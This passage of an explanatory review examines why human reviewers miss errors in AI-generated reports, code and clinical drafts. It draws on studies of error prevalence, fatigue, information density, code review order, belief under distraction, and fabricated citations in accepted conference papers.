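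That limit holds only if the volume of work stays the same. If a reviewer checks three reports instead of one, more false claims get through in total. The harm done by missed errors also matters more than their average number, and the errors that reviewers miss may be the more harmful ones.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot because developers can remove obvious errors more easily than subtle ones. In that case, the miss rate would rise even if reviewers looked just as carefully, so a rising miss rate would not by itself prove a low-prevalence effect.

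It is also unclear what counts as a rare target in a long document. In the baggage experiment, people made one decision per bag. With the better model, 1% of the manager's claims are false, but if the errors fall independently, about 87% of 200-claim reports still contain at least one. The low-prevalence effect could be much weaker for a manager who thinks in terms of reports, and so expects an error in nearly every one, than for a manager who judges each claim separately and expects almost never to find an error. Reviewers might even become fussier when errors are rare, since people sometimes widen their idea of a target when clear examples become scarce. Cox contrasts this tendency, known as prevalence-induced concept change, with the low-prevalence effect.

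Code review records offer some evidence from real work, though they do not isolate the effect of error prevalence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with this code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline commenting fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the link with experience remained after accounting for calendar date, though only 65% of reviewers showed it. That analysis found no trend in approval of human-written code.

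Neither analysis counted the defects reviewers let through. Reviewers who have learned that an agent is usually right have some reason to approve more of its work, just as the manager had reason to raise her criterion. *Habituation at the Gate* attributes the pattern to habit under a growing workload, partly because changes waited 3.5 times as long for review. But a long wait is evidence of a queue, not a measure of cognitive load.

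### Does checking AI output wear people out?

Fatigue is harder to study than the rarity of errors, because researchers have to follow people over time and separate the effects of tiredness from those of practice. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 participants three Python programming tasks. They compared three AI assistants, which used inline suggestions, chat or structured prompting, with a condition without AI. All three assistants used the same language model, so differences between them came from the interface.

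With the assistants, participants reported less workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code, with trade-offs that varied by interface. But their stress and fatigue rose during the tasks. Fan and colleagues wanted to know how much of this rise came from checking and repairing the assistant's code, so they built an index of verification load from participants' failed attempts, time before first compiling the code, amount of rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. The index accounted for part of the rise.

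The experimenters could assign interfaces but not verification load. A programmer who is struggling or already tired will also pause, fail and rewrite more, so some of the link may come from fatigue raising the index. The tasks were short, came with a controlled way to test whether the code was correct, and took place in one session, apart from a small follow-up the next day. The outcomes also don't separate errors that participants overlooked in the assistant's code from other faults, so the experiment cannot show that tired programmers missed more of the assistant's errors.

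In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding Java code, AI assistance increased measured load for both small and large pieces of code, including among people who knew Java better. The proposed explanation is that participants still had to understand the code and now also had to compare the AI's account with their own. Fan and colleagues may have found lower workload because an assistant that writes code takes over some of the writing.

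The extra load in the Java experiment also persisted after the experimenters took the AI away. This could mean that using the AI had drained people's attention, or that they had got used to working more slowly, much as Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after their timer was gone. A test of depletion would need to follow reviewers through hours of checking, with equally hard-to-spot errors planted early and late.

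### The "brain fry" survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) make much larger claims about exhaustion and errors in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a *Harvard Business Review* article. They surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it.

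Workers with brain fry reported 39% more major errors and 11% more minor ones than other workers, according to a summary by Particle News. They also reported 33% more decision fatigue. Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The error comparison includes at most about 200 people with brain fry, since 14% of the whole sample would be 208 and not everyone used AI.

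A survey taken at one time cannot establish whether the exhaustion or the mistakes came first. Oversight may have exhausted people and caused them to make mistakes. But people who had made serious mistakes may also have started checking more and become exhausted, or a heavy workload may have caused both. Axios notes that early adopters and people with a reputation as high performers were especially affected, and they may well have the most demanding jobs. If long hours doubled a worker's errors, and 80% of those with brain fry worked long hours compared with 30% of everyone else, the first group would make 38% more errors even if AI had no effect.

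The errors are self-reported too. Someone who feels foggy may remember more mistakes, or be readier to admit them, than a colleague who made just as many. The definition of brain fry also includes its cause, so anyone who says yes has already attributed the fatigue to AI rather than to poor sleep or a difficult manager. And the question covered any time in the past, so the fatigue and the mistakes may not have occurred together.

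Bedard and several co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. That is a reason to look closely at the wording, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), the firm's notice of the article, states that brain fry "can increase employee errors", a causal claim that the survey cannot support. The figures also don't separate errors in AI output that a reviewer failed to catch from other errors. A worker could have counted sending an email to the wrong client as a major error.

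## Information density

Information density is the number of separately checkable claims, or of dependencies between them, in a given length of output. Two ten-page reports can take very different amounts of work to review. One may contain 20 checkable claims and the other 120. The claims in one may be independent, while in the other a sentence on page 9 is true only if a condition on page 2 holds.

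A text's length, the number of claims in it and the dependencies between its passages strain a reviewer in different ways. A longer text takes longer to read, and the last pages may get less attention than the first. Each extra claim is one more thing to look up, which takes time but little working memory, because the reviewer can finish one check before starting the next. When two distant passages depend on each other, she has to keep one in mind while she judges the other. Halving a report's pages while keeping every claim saves some reading, but it doubles the number of claims per page and leaves the same number of checks.

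### Checking 120 claims in half an hour

Suppose the hospital manager's next report has 120 checkable claims, three of them fabricated, and each check takes two minutes. Checking everything would take four hours. In half an hour she can check 15 claims. If she picks them at random and never makes a mistake, her chance of catching at least one fabrication is

$$1 - \frac{105 \times 104 \times 103}{120 \times 119 \times 118} \approx 33\%$$

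The fraction is the chance that all three fabrications are among the 105 claims she leaves unchecked. Her chance of catching all three is

$$\frac{15 \times 14 \times 13}{120 \times 119 \times 118} \approx 0.2\%$$

In 50 minutes she could check 25 claims chosen at random, which would give her about an even chance of catching at least one of the three errors. To have a 95% chance of catching all three, she would need to check 118 of the 120 claims. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find out that a report is unreliable, but a poor way to correct it. She misses errors here only because she runs out of time, as with the 20 citations she had ten minutes to check.

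The number of claims is realistic. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found medians of 78 and 74 in-text citations per report in two sets of reports from an AI tool for searching scientific literature. Two minutes per check may be optimistic. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles with the help of several tools and reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or one every four minutes. At that pace, the manager would check only seven claims in half an hour, and her chance of catching a fabrication would fall to 17%. However, the Asta reports often cited the same publication repeatedly, so a reviewer who has opened a source can sometimes check several claims against it.

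She can improve her odds by picking her 15 claims from the riskiest ones instead of from the whole report. Suppose she sorts the report into 30 claims that look risky, such as precise figures and unfamiliar citations, and 90 that look safe, then checks 15 of the risky ones at random.

| Where the three fabrications are | Average number caught | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of catching all three |
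|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (random 15 of 120) | 0.4 | 33% | 0.2% |
| All three among the risky claims | 1.5 | 89% | 11% |
| Two among the risky claims | 1.0 | 76% | 0% |
| One among the risky claims | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| None among the risky claims | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Sorting claims by risk helps the reviewer whenever the quarter she classes as risky contains more than a quarter of the fabrications. But she will miss any fabrication she classes as safe. Sorting at five seconds per claim also uses ten of her 30 minutes, so she can check only ten claims. Even if all three fabrications are among the risky claims, her chance of catching at least one is then 72%, which is still more than twice her chance with random checking.

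A reviewer may also want to check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. Participants in the *U-Lens* (2026) user study faced this kind of choice. They read a long AI answer, selected the parts they considered important to verify, and had to spend five "verification credits" on them before moving on.

### What length does to readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations help people judge an AI's answers. In the experiments that varied length, 179 participants each saw 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), and others with a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a statement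 of the model's confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this ability as the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be chance.

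The researchers suggest that participants processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of quality. The researchers varied the length of the explanations but did not measure cognitive load, and even the long explanations were only about a paragraph. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the multiple-choice answers, so longer explanations may have given them more to read but nothing they could assess. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old.

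Length can be a reason to doubt an answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tended to be longer than correct ones, and that measuring length often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. A reader who trusts longer answers more would then tend to trust the hallucinated ones more. The pattern may not hold for other models or for whole reports, which may be long because the subject requires it.

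Shortening an AI's responses does not always make its errors easier to detect. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with an AI's help, and the experimenters varied the length of its responses. When the AI was wrong, participants were most likely to answer correctly if its response was of medium length. With short or long responses, they chose the AI's wrong answer more often. Overload might explain this result for long responses, but hardly for short ones. Perhaps a short response contains too little reasoning for a reader to find fault with.

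In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health for signs of difficulty, such as users repeating a request or asking what a response meant. Response length had no fixed relationship with these signs. Among short responses, more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as responses grew longer. The researchers did not measure cognitive load directly, and their method can't detect missed errors, because users who overlook an error have no reason to ask about it.

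### Why later files get less attention

Code review offers a cleaner test of what happens towards the end of a long review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of human-written code. The files were similar in length (44 to 63 lines). The first and last files each contained one bug, and the experimenters swapped these two files for about half of the participants. The two files were unconnected, so any effect of position could not come from having to relate them.

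One bug left out customers at membership level 2 from a 10% discount meant for levels 2 to 4. When the file with this bug came first, 61% of participants found it, compared with 36% when the file came last, a 64% reduction in the odds of finding it. The other bug was a missing instruction that made the program continue into the next case and charge the wrong shipping cost. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

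Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines or working memory runs down during a review, but they measured neither. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so reviewers may have missed more in the last file simply because they spent less time on it.

Afterwards, about three-quarters of the participants said that position had not affected whether they found the bugs. Most of them could have been right, because the 25-percentage-point gap for the discount bug could arise if position changed the outcome for only about a quarter of the participants. The researchers, however, treat these answers as a mismatch between what developers believe and what happens.

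The effect looks smaller in the records of real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. They counted a file as having a bug that reviewers missed if the next change to it was a bug fix. The share of files with missed bugs rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This measure is rough, since the next fix may address a bug that was in the file before the pull request.

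The number of files had a larger effect on how much reviewers commented. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, going from five files to 20 cuts the odds by about three-quarters. Yet bug rates were lowest for files in changes of around ten files and higher in both very small and very large changes. Rahman and colleagues think a very small change may give reviewers too little context. They too inferred cognitive load from the size of the change rather than measuring it.

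### Errors that span distant passages

Checking claims one at a time is a poor way to find errors that lie in the relationship between claims. If the manager checks 15 of her 120 claims at random, she has a 12.5% chance of checking any given claim, but only a 1.5% chance of checking both halves of a given contradiction. For an argument spread over three claims, like the one about the rota, the chance of checking all three is 0.2%.

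The reviewer also can't compare every claim with every other claim. The report's 120 claims form 7,140 pairs, and checking them at ten seconds a pair would take almost 20 hours. Most pairs are unrelated, so in practice she depends on noticing that a claim on page 9 bears on one she read on page 2. To notice that, she needs working memory, good notes or enough knowledge of the subject to expect the connection.

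*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined scientific papers written by nine AI research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who searched an agent's files for such a number would therefore almost always find it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to compare the number, its description in the paper and the record of the experiment it came from. The analysis covered the agents' errors and automated ways to detect them, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers miss them.

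The best evidence that working memory matters here comes from human-written code. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted extra defects in the code, some of which a reviewer could find by looking in one place. Others were "delocalized", meaning that the reviewer had to combine information from several parts of the code. In one, a line passed two values to another piece of code in the wrong order, and a reviewer could see the mistake only by comparing the line with the definition elsewhere.

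Of the 50 developers, 45 also took a working memory test in which they remembered letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalized defects, of which there were only six. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the other defects it was about zero (−0.01). Hardly any developers with low scores found many delocalized defects, but many with high scores missed them too. The time developers spent reviewing was a stronger predictor than their memory scores.

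Reviewers also found 59% of the defects in the small change, compared with 35% in the large ones. Because the changes contained different defects, Baum and colleagues made a fairer comparison using only defects in which values were swapped. Reviewers found the swapped-value defect in the small change 76% of the time. One of the two swapped-value defects in a large change was found by 36% of those who reviewed that change before the other large one.

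If the large changes had overloaded people, those with less working memory should have suffered most, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. They concluded that they could not tell overload from a decision to put in less effort. They had measured each reviewer's working memory capacity but only assumed that larger changes imposed more load. Their test of ordering was also inconclusive. 26 participants found the large change with the worse ordering more complicated and 13 found it less complicated, but the ordering had no reliable effect on how many defects they found per hour.

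### An explanation is also something to read

An AI's explanation can add to a reader's load, as it did in the Java experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. Twenty computer science students each studied six pieces of code of about 30 to 70 lines. For three of the pieces, they could consult Gemini, Google's chatbot, on a second screen. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece, with the code still in view but without the chatbot.

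During the tasks, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button on their thumb when they felt it. With AI help, they reacted 11.2% more slowly on average, a sign of higher load. Typing to the chatbot would also slow the presses, so the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. The slowdown was 12.7% while students studied the code and 6.9% while they answered the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available.

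The students' own ratings showed no reliable change in workload or difficulty. With only 20 people, a small change could have gone undetected, but the result fits the idea that people don't always notice extra load. The slowdown was about the same for the shortest code (8.9%) as for the longest (9.5%), which suggests that much of it came from dealing with the chatbot and not from the amount of code.

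There was no evidence that the AI improved comprehension. Students averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with it and 3.23 without it. They got full marks on 50% of the tasks with AI and 58% without, so even a very helpful explanation could not have raised scores much. Scores had more room to fall, but the average was almost the same with AI. Harder questions might have revealed a benefit.

The experiment measured load and comprehension. It did not test whether students missed errors, since no mistakes were planted in the code or the chatbot's explanations. Slower reactions may also mean that students were thinking harder about the code, which could help a reviewer. About a quarter of the students described relying on the explanations instead of reading the code, and one of them said they had "missed a lot of vital information" as a result. The participants were novices using the chatbot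 in a separate browser window, so experienced developers with an assistant built into their software might experience less load.

### When a summary lightens the load

A summary or explanation can reduce load if it is accurate and appears where the reader needs it. For example, a note beside the conclusion on page 9 of the staffing report could explain that only fully staffed wards adopted the rota, with a link to page 5. The manager would no longer have to remember page 5 or discover for herself that it matters. She should still check the note, but following a link to one passage is much easier than searching for a connection she doesn't know exists. In an appendix, the same note would be one more thing to read and relate to the argument. If the note wrongly stated that all kinds of wards had adopted the rota, she would be worse off than without it.

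*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that prepares a report on the evidence for a scientific paper's claims. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers under different conditions. With the reports, they found an average of 9.4 issues per paper in 24.8 minutes, including the time spent reading the report and checking the evidence. They found 5.6 issues in 95.6 minutes when working alone, and 7.1 in 33.7 minutes with OpenAI's Codex as their assistant. The study did not measure cognitive load, but its results suggest that extra material does not always make reviewing harder.

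Explanations can help people catch an AI's wrong answers to reasoning questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the American law school entrance test. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanation and 27.5% when they saw only the answer.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared AI chat assistants with graphical displays for industrial decisions. The chat assistants seemed to reduce information load in simpler tasks, but less so as complexity grew. One likely reason is that a graphical display keeps several pieces of information in view at once, while a conversation presents them in sequence, so the user must remember the earlier ones. For the rota argument, a small table of adoption, staffing and departures might help the manager more than another paragraph about them.

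## Fabricated facts in generated text

The invented citation on page 4 of the staffing report looks like the others in the list. It has authors, a year, a sensible title and the name of a journal that publishes such work. The hospital manager doesn't recognise it, but she doesn't recognise most of the real ones either, and nothing else in the report contradicts it.

Many fabricated facts raise no suspicion because they read as smoothly as the true sentences around them, fit the subject, and concern things the reader doesn't know. If a hospital manager reviews a generated report that contains a fabricated citation, she has nothing in memory to compare it with, so she would probably miss it even on a quiet afternoon unless she searched for the article. If the report listed 40,000 nurses at her hospital, she would notice without looking anything up, because she knows roughly how many there are,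 though under heavy load she might miss that too. For errors like the citation, overload matters mainly if it stops her from searching or makes her lose track of what a search turned up.

### Small and large fabrications

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, compared how believable people find minor and major fabrications. They had GPT-3.5, now an old model, answer 54 general questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer. For example, the model correctly answered that the sun looks white from space. In the minor fabrication the sun had a pale violet hue, while in the major one it was neon green and space agencies had kept this secret.

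Each of 419 people in the United States rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of them saw every answer beside a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Average accuracy rating | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

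The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of hallucination and left ratings of correct answers almost unchanged, so it didn't just make people more suspicious of everything. But it had less effect on the minor hallucinations, which people still rated above the middle of the scale. These averages don't show how many people missed the errors, because an average of 3.13 could mean that most people were unsure, or that some believed the answer and others didn't.

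The experiment neither manipulated nor measured cognitive load. Nahar and colleagues also had the hallucinations generated deliberately, and the one about the violet sun included the word "surprisingly", which might alert a careful reader. An invented citation in a real report usually has no such clue.

### Brain activity when people detect or miss a hallucination

A reviewer who accepts a false claim may not have noticed the error, or she may have noticed it and decided not to object. Her answer is the same either way. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference between the two cases in EEG recordings from 27 volunteers.

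In each trial, a volunteer studied a picture for six seconds. The picture then disappeared, and a sentence describing it appeared one word at a time, with three-quarters of a second for each word. An AI model had written the sentences, and half of the 120 contained a hallucination, such as an object that wasn't in the picture. At the end of each sentence, the volunteer said whether the sentence matched the picture. Volunteers were right 84% of the time.

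The researchers compared the brain's average response to hallucinated words with its average response to correct ones. When volunteers detected a hallucination, the hallucinated word produced stronger signals than correct words did, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared.

| Time after the word appeared | Usual interpretation of the signal | Stronger for detected hallucinations than for correct words | Stronger for detected hallucinations than for missed ones |
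|---|---|---|---|
| 50–120 ms | Early attention | Yes | Yes |
| 120–280 ms | Attention to something unexpected | Yes | Yes |
| 280–550 ms | Fitting the word's meaning into its context | Yes | No significant difference |
| 550–750 ms | Reconsidering the sentence | Yes | Yes |

The researchers found no significant difference between the recordings for missed hallucinations and those for correct words in any of these periods. They also trained computer programs to recognise hallucinated words from the recordings alone. Given one hallucination and one correct word, the best program picked out the hallucination 94% of the time when the volunteer had detected it, but only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the volunteer had missed it.

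Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent hallucinations fail to trigger the mental processes people use to check facts. The recordings can't show that this caused the misses. People who notice a mismatch respond to it, so the missing signals may simply reflect that the volunteers didn't notice. The result still counts against the idea that volunteers noticed the hallucinations and kept quiet, since noticing should have left some sign in the recordings.

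That evidence is fairly thin. Volunteers detected nearly nine in ten hallucinations, so each missed only about seven, and the analysis could reliably find only medium or large differences. In the period linked to meaning, brain responses to missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from responses to detected ones either, and Zhu and colleagues think volunteers may have registered the conflict without being aware of it. The programs also did little better than chance at distinguishing detected hallucinations from missed ones. That is odd if the brain responds so differently to the two, though the shortage of missed examples could explain it.

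The experimenters did not vary load. They interpret some of the stronger early signals as a sign of higher load, but that load accompanied successful detection rather than preventing it. The volunteers had also just seen the picture, so they had all the information they needed, unlike the manager looking at her citation.

### Does distraction make people believe false statements?

The experiments that most directly link load to belief in false statements drew on a disagreement between the seventeenth-century philosophers Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can understand a claim first and decide later whether to believe it, while Spinoza thought that people believe a claim as they understand it and need a further step to reject it. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people before that step should leave them believing false claims but not affect their beliefs about true ones.

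Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990) with 35 students, who read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The experimenters told the students that the unfamiliar words were Hopi, but had made the words up so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say which sentences had been true and which false.

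| | Correctly identified without interruption | Correctly identified after interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |

Interruption also raised the share of false sentences that students called true from 21% to 33%, and slightly lowered the share of true sentences that they called false. Spinoza's view predicts this pattern. However, each student had only two interrupted true sentences and two interrupted false ones, so each percentage in the right-hand column comes from about 70 judgements.

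In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone asked participants to act as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other milder. They influenced decisions more when participants also had to search for digits while reading them. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much participants liked a student they had read about.

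All these experiments put participants under load or time pressure, which makes them unusually relevant to overload. But the experimenters told participants which statements were false, whereas a reviewer of AI output has to find that out herself. The experiments therefore most closely match what happens after she has identified a false statement. Suppose the manager searches for the article cited on page 4, learns that it doesn't exist, and answers the phone before marking it. An hour later she may remember the citation as one she checked and found to be fine.

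Later experiments narrowed the claim. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argued that "a twyrin is a doctor" is an unusual statement because learning that it is false reveals nothing about what a twyrin is. They showed 20 students statements about strangers. Some were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". Others were informative when false, such as "this person owns a television", since someone without a television is unlike most people. Interrupting the students made them misremember false statements as true only if the statements were uninformative when false.

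By this reasoning, some fabrications in AI output should be easier to remember as false than others. A reviewer who learns that a drug regulator did not reject a vaccine can remember that the regulator approved it. A reviewer who learns that an article doesn't exist has no correct fact to remember instead, so may be more likely to forget that it was fake. Nobody in these experiments reviewed citations, so applying the result to them is a guess.

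Another objection concerns the answers that participants could give. In *Descartes Versus Spinoza* (Street and Richardson, 2015), people judged whether speakers were telling the truth and updated their answers as they went along. They leaned towards truth in the first moments when they had to choose between truth and lie, but not when they could also answer "unsure". Street and Richardson concluded that people in doubt don't automatically believe a statement, but guess "true" if forced to answer because most of what they hear is true.

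That experiment did not distract anyone, so *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (Street and Kingstone, 2016) repeated the comparison with an interrupting tone. About 80 students watched silent clips of people speaking, learned whether each had lied, and later tried to recall this. Interruption increased the proportion of "truth" answers among students who had to pick truth or lie, but not among those who could say they were unsure. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes a 2019 paper by Nadarevic and Erdfelder that also points to guessing. They reproduced the original pattern with made-up translations, but in a statistical model that separated memory from guessing, the pattern came from people guessing "true" more often after an interruption. With trivia statements, interruption damaged memory for both true and false labels.

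The guessing explanation fits the evidence better than automatic belief does, and it is easier to apply to reviewers. Under cognitive load, a reviewer has less information about a claim, and if she must still answer, she guesses based on what is usually true. Since most claims in most AI output are true, she will guess that the claim is true, which is usually right but misses the false claims she is there to catch. A form that offers only "approve" and "reject" would push her to guess.

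Prior knowledge also affects whether people notice errors. The Psychonomic Society's account gives the example "soft soap is edible", which people quickly recognise as false even when distracted. Reviewers can reject the hospital with 40,000 nurses in the same way, but the invented article is more like the twyrin example because they usually have no relevant knowledge to check it against.

False statements may influence people even without cognitive load. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports for 74 students in Brussels, who listened to one speaker reading true statements and another reading false ones. Half of the students also had to count forms of the French verb for "to have". The false statements influenced both groups' judgements of the criminals about equally. In the 1993 experiment, too, undistracted readers gave sentences of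 7.03 years when false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder, according to the essay site Read the Sequences. Pantazi and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker when statements came in a list instead of a story. AI reports are usually closer to stories, so some false claims may influence reviewers even when they have plenty of time and no distractions.

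### Doctors who edited a draft and left the error in

Some doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

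Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four AI-drafted messages. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Not all of these are hallucinations in the strict sense, since some of the harm came from omissions.

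At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed the errors in two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent each erroneous draft without any edits. At least four others per draft edited the message but left the error in, so edits alone would not have shown an employer that a physician had checked the draft carefully.

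Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the worst of these misses. Primary care physicians know what ketoacidosis looks like, yet only five of them flagged the reply about the child. They could compare the draft with the patient's message and didn't need to look anything up. The drafts may have shaped how they read the messages, but all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the same signs when writing a reply themselves.

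The experimenters did not manipulate load, so they did not test whether overload caused the physicians to miss errors. In their questionnaire, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, which suggests that overload was not the cause, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Such ratings can mislead, as the driving experiment with the memory task showed, and the physicians may have felt less loaded partly because they were checking less. Biro and colleagues suggested explanations including over-reliance, burnout and a decline in vigilance after a run of good drafts. The vigilance explanation looks weak, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors and each draft stayed on the screen until the physician sent it.

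AI drafts can also create work for clinicians. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. It defines "editing load" as the amount of text a clinician would have to add or delete, which is different from cognitive load. In one test of three small models without special adaptation, on average about 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of that reply. The models were especially poor at asking patients for more information.

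These figures probably overstate how much editing the drafts would need, since a draft can differ from a clinician's own reply without containing an error or anything she would change. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported the researchers' conclusion that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing a reply, though they have not yet measured how long editing takes. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guessed that a draft would bring much benefit only if doctors had to change less than 30% of it. He also said that colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

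Measurements from clinics show small or inconsistent time savings. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. It reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that objective time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

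None of this research tests whether editing makes doctors miss more errors. A doctor who is busy shortening a wordy draft could pay less attention to whether it is right. Editing could also help doctors catch errors, since rewriting most of a reply requires thinking about what it should contain. Some physicians edited the erroneous drafts and left the errors in, but this shows only that editing doesn't always remove errors.

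### Invented citations in accepted papers

Scientific papers are a rare case where fabricated facts can be counted after human review, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

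The best-documented batch of fabricated citations comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. Its software flagged citations it couldn't find, and its staff checked them by hand, confirming 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, because another conference, ICLR, has since hired it to check submissions (Fortune, 2026), but its list of fabricated citations is public and others can check it.

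Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious flaw.

| Main flaw | Citations | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | Searching for the title |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | Comparing every detail with the real publication |
| A working link or identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 | Opening the link and comparing the titles |
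| Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | Reading the citation |
| A plausible title for a work that doesn't exist | 1 | Searching for the title |

Ansari argues that reviewers missed the citations because each combined several forms of deception and so passed several quick checks at once. The finding that every citation was compound is weaker than it sounds, since the method assigned each one a main and a secondary category. The explanation is plausible for the four citations with hijacked links, because a reviewer who clicked would land on a real paper and might look no further. It is also plausible for some of the mixed citations, which name researchers a reviewer may know.

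The author name "Firstname Lastname" is obviously wrong even without a search, so most likely no reviewer read the entry. A reviewer may instead have taken it for a formatting slip that the authors would fix. Authors also usually revise their papers after acceptance, so reviewers may never have seen some of the fabricated citations.

Searching for a cited title can also fail to expose a fabrication. Ansari traced one fabricated citation to the reference list of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. A reviewer who searched for that title could have found another paper citing it and concluded that the cited work existed.

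A citation that survived review therefore doesn't show that the reviewers checked it and were fooled. It doesn't show that they checked nothing, either. Suppose a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and each of four reviewers looks up five at random without ever making a mistake. The chance that at least one of them picks the invented reference is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{50}\right)^4 \approx 34\%$$

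About two-thirds of such papers would get through, even if their reviewers made 20 checks without error. This fits the NeurIPS papers fairly well, since 92% of those with fabricated citations had only one or two.

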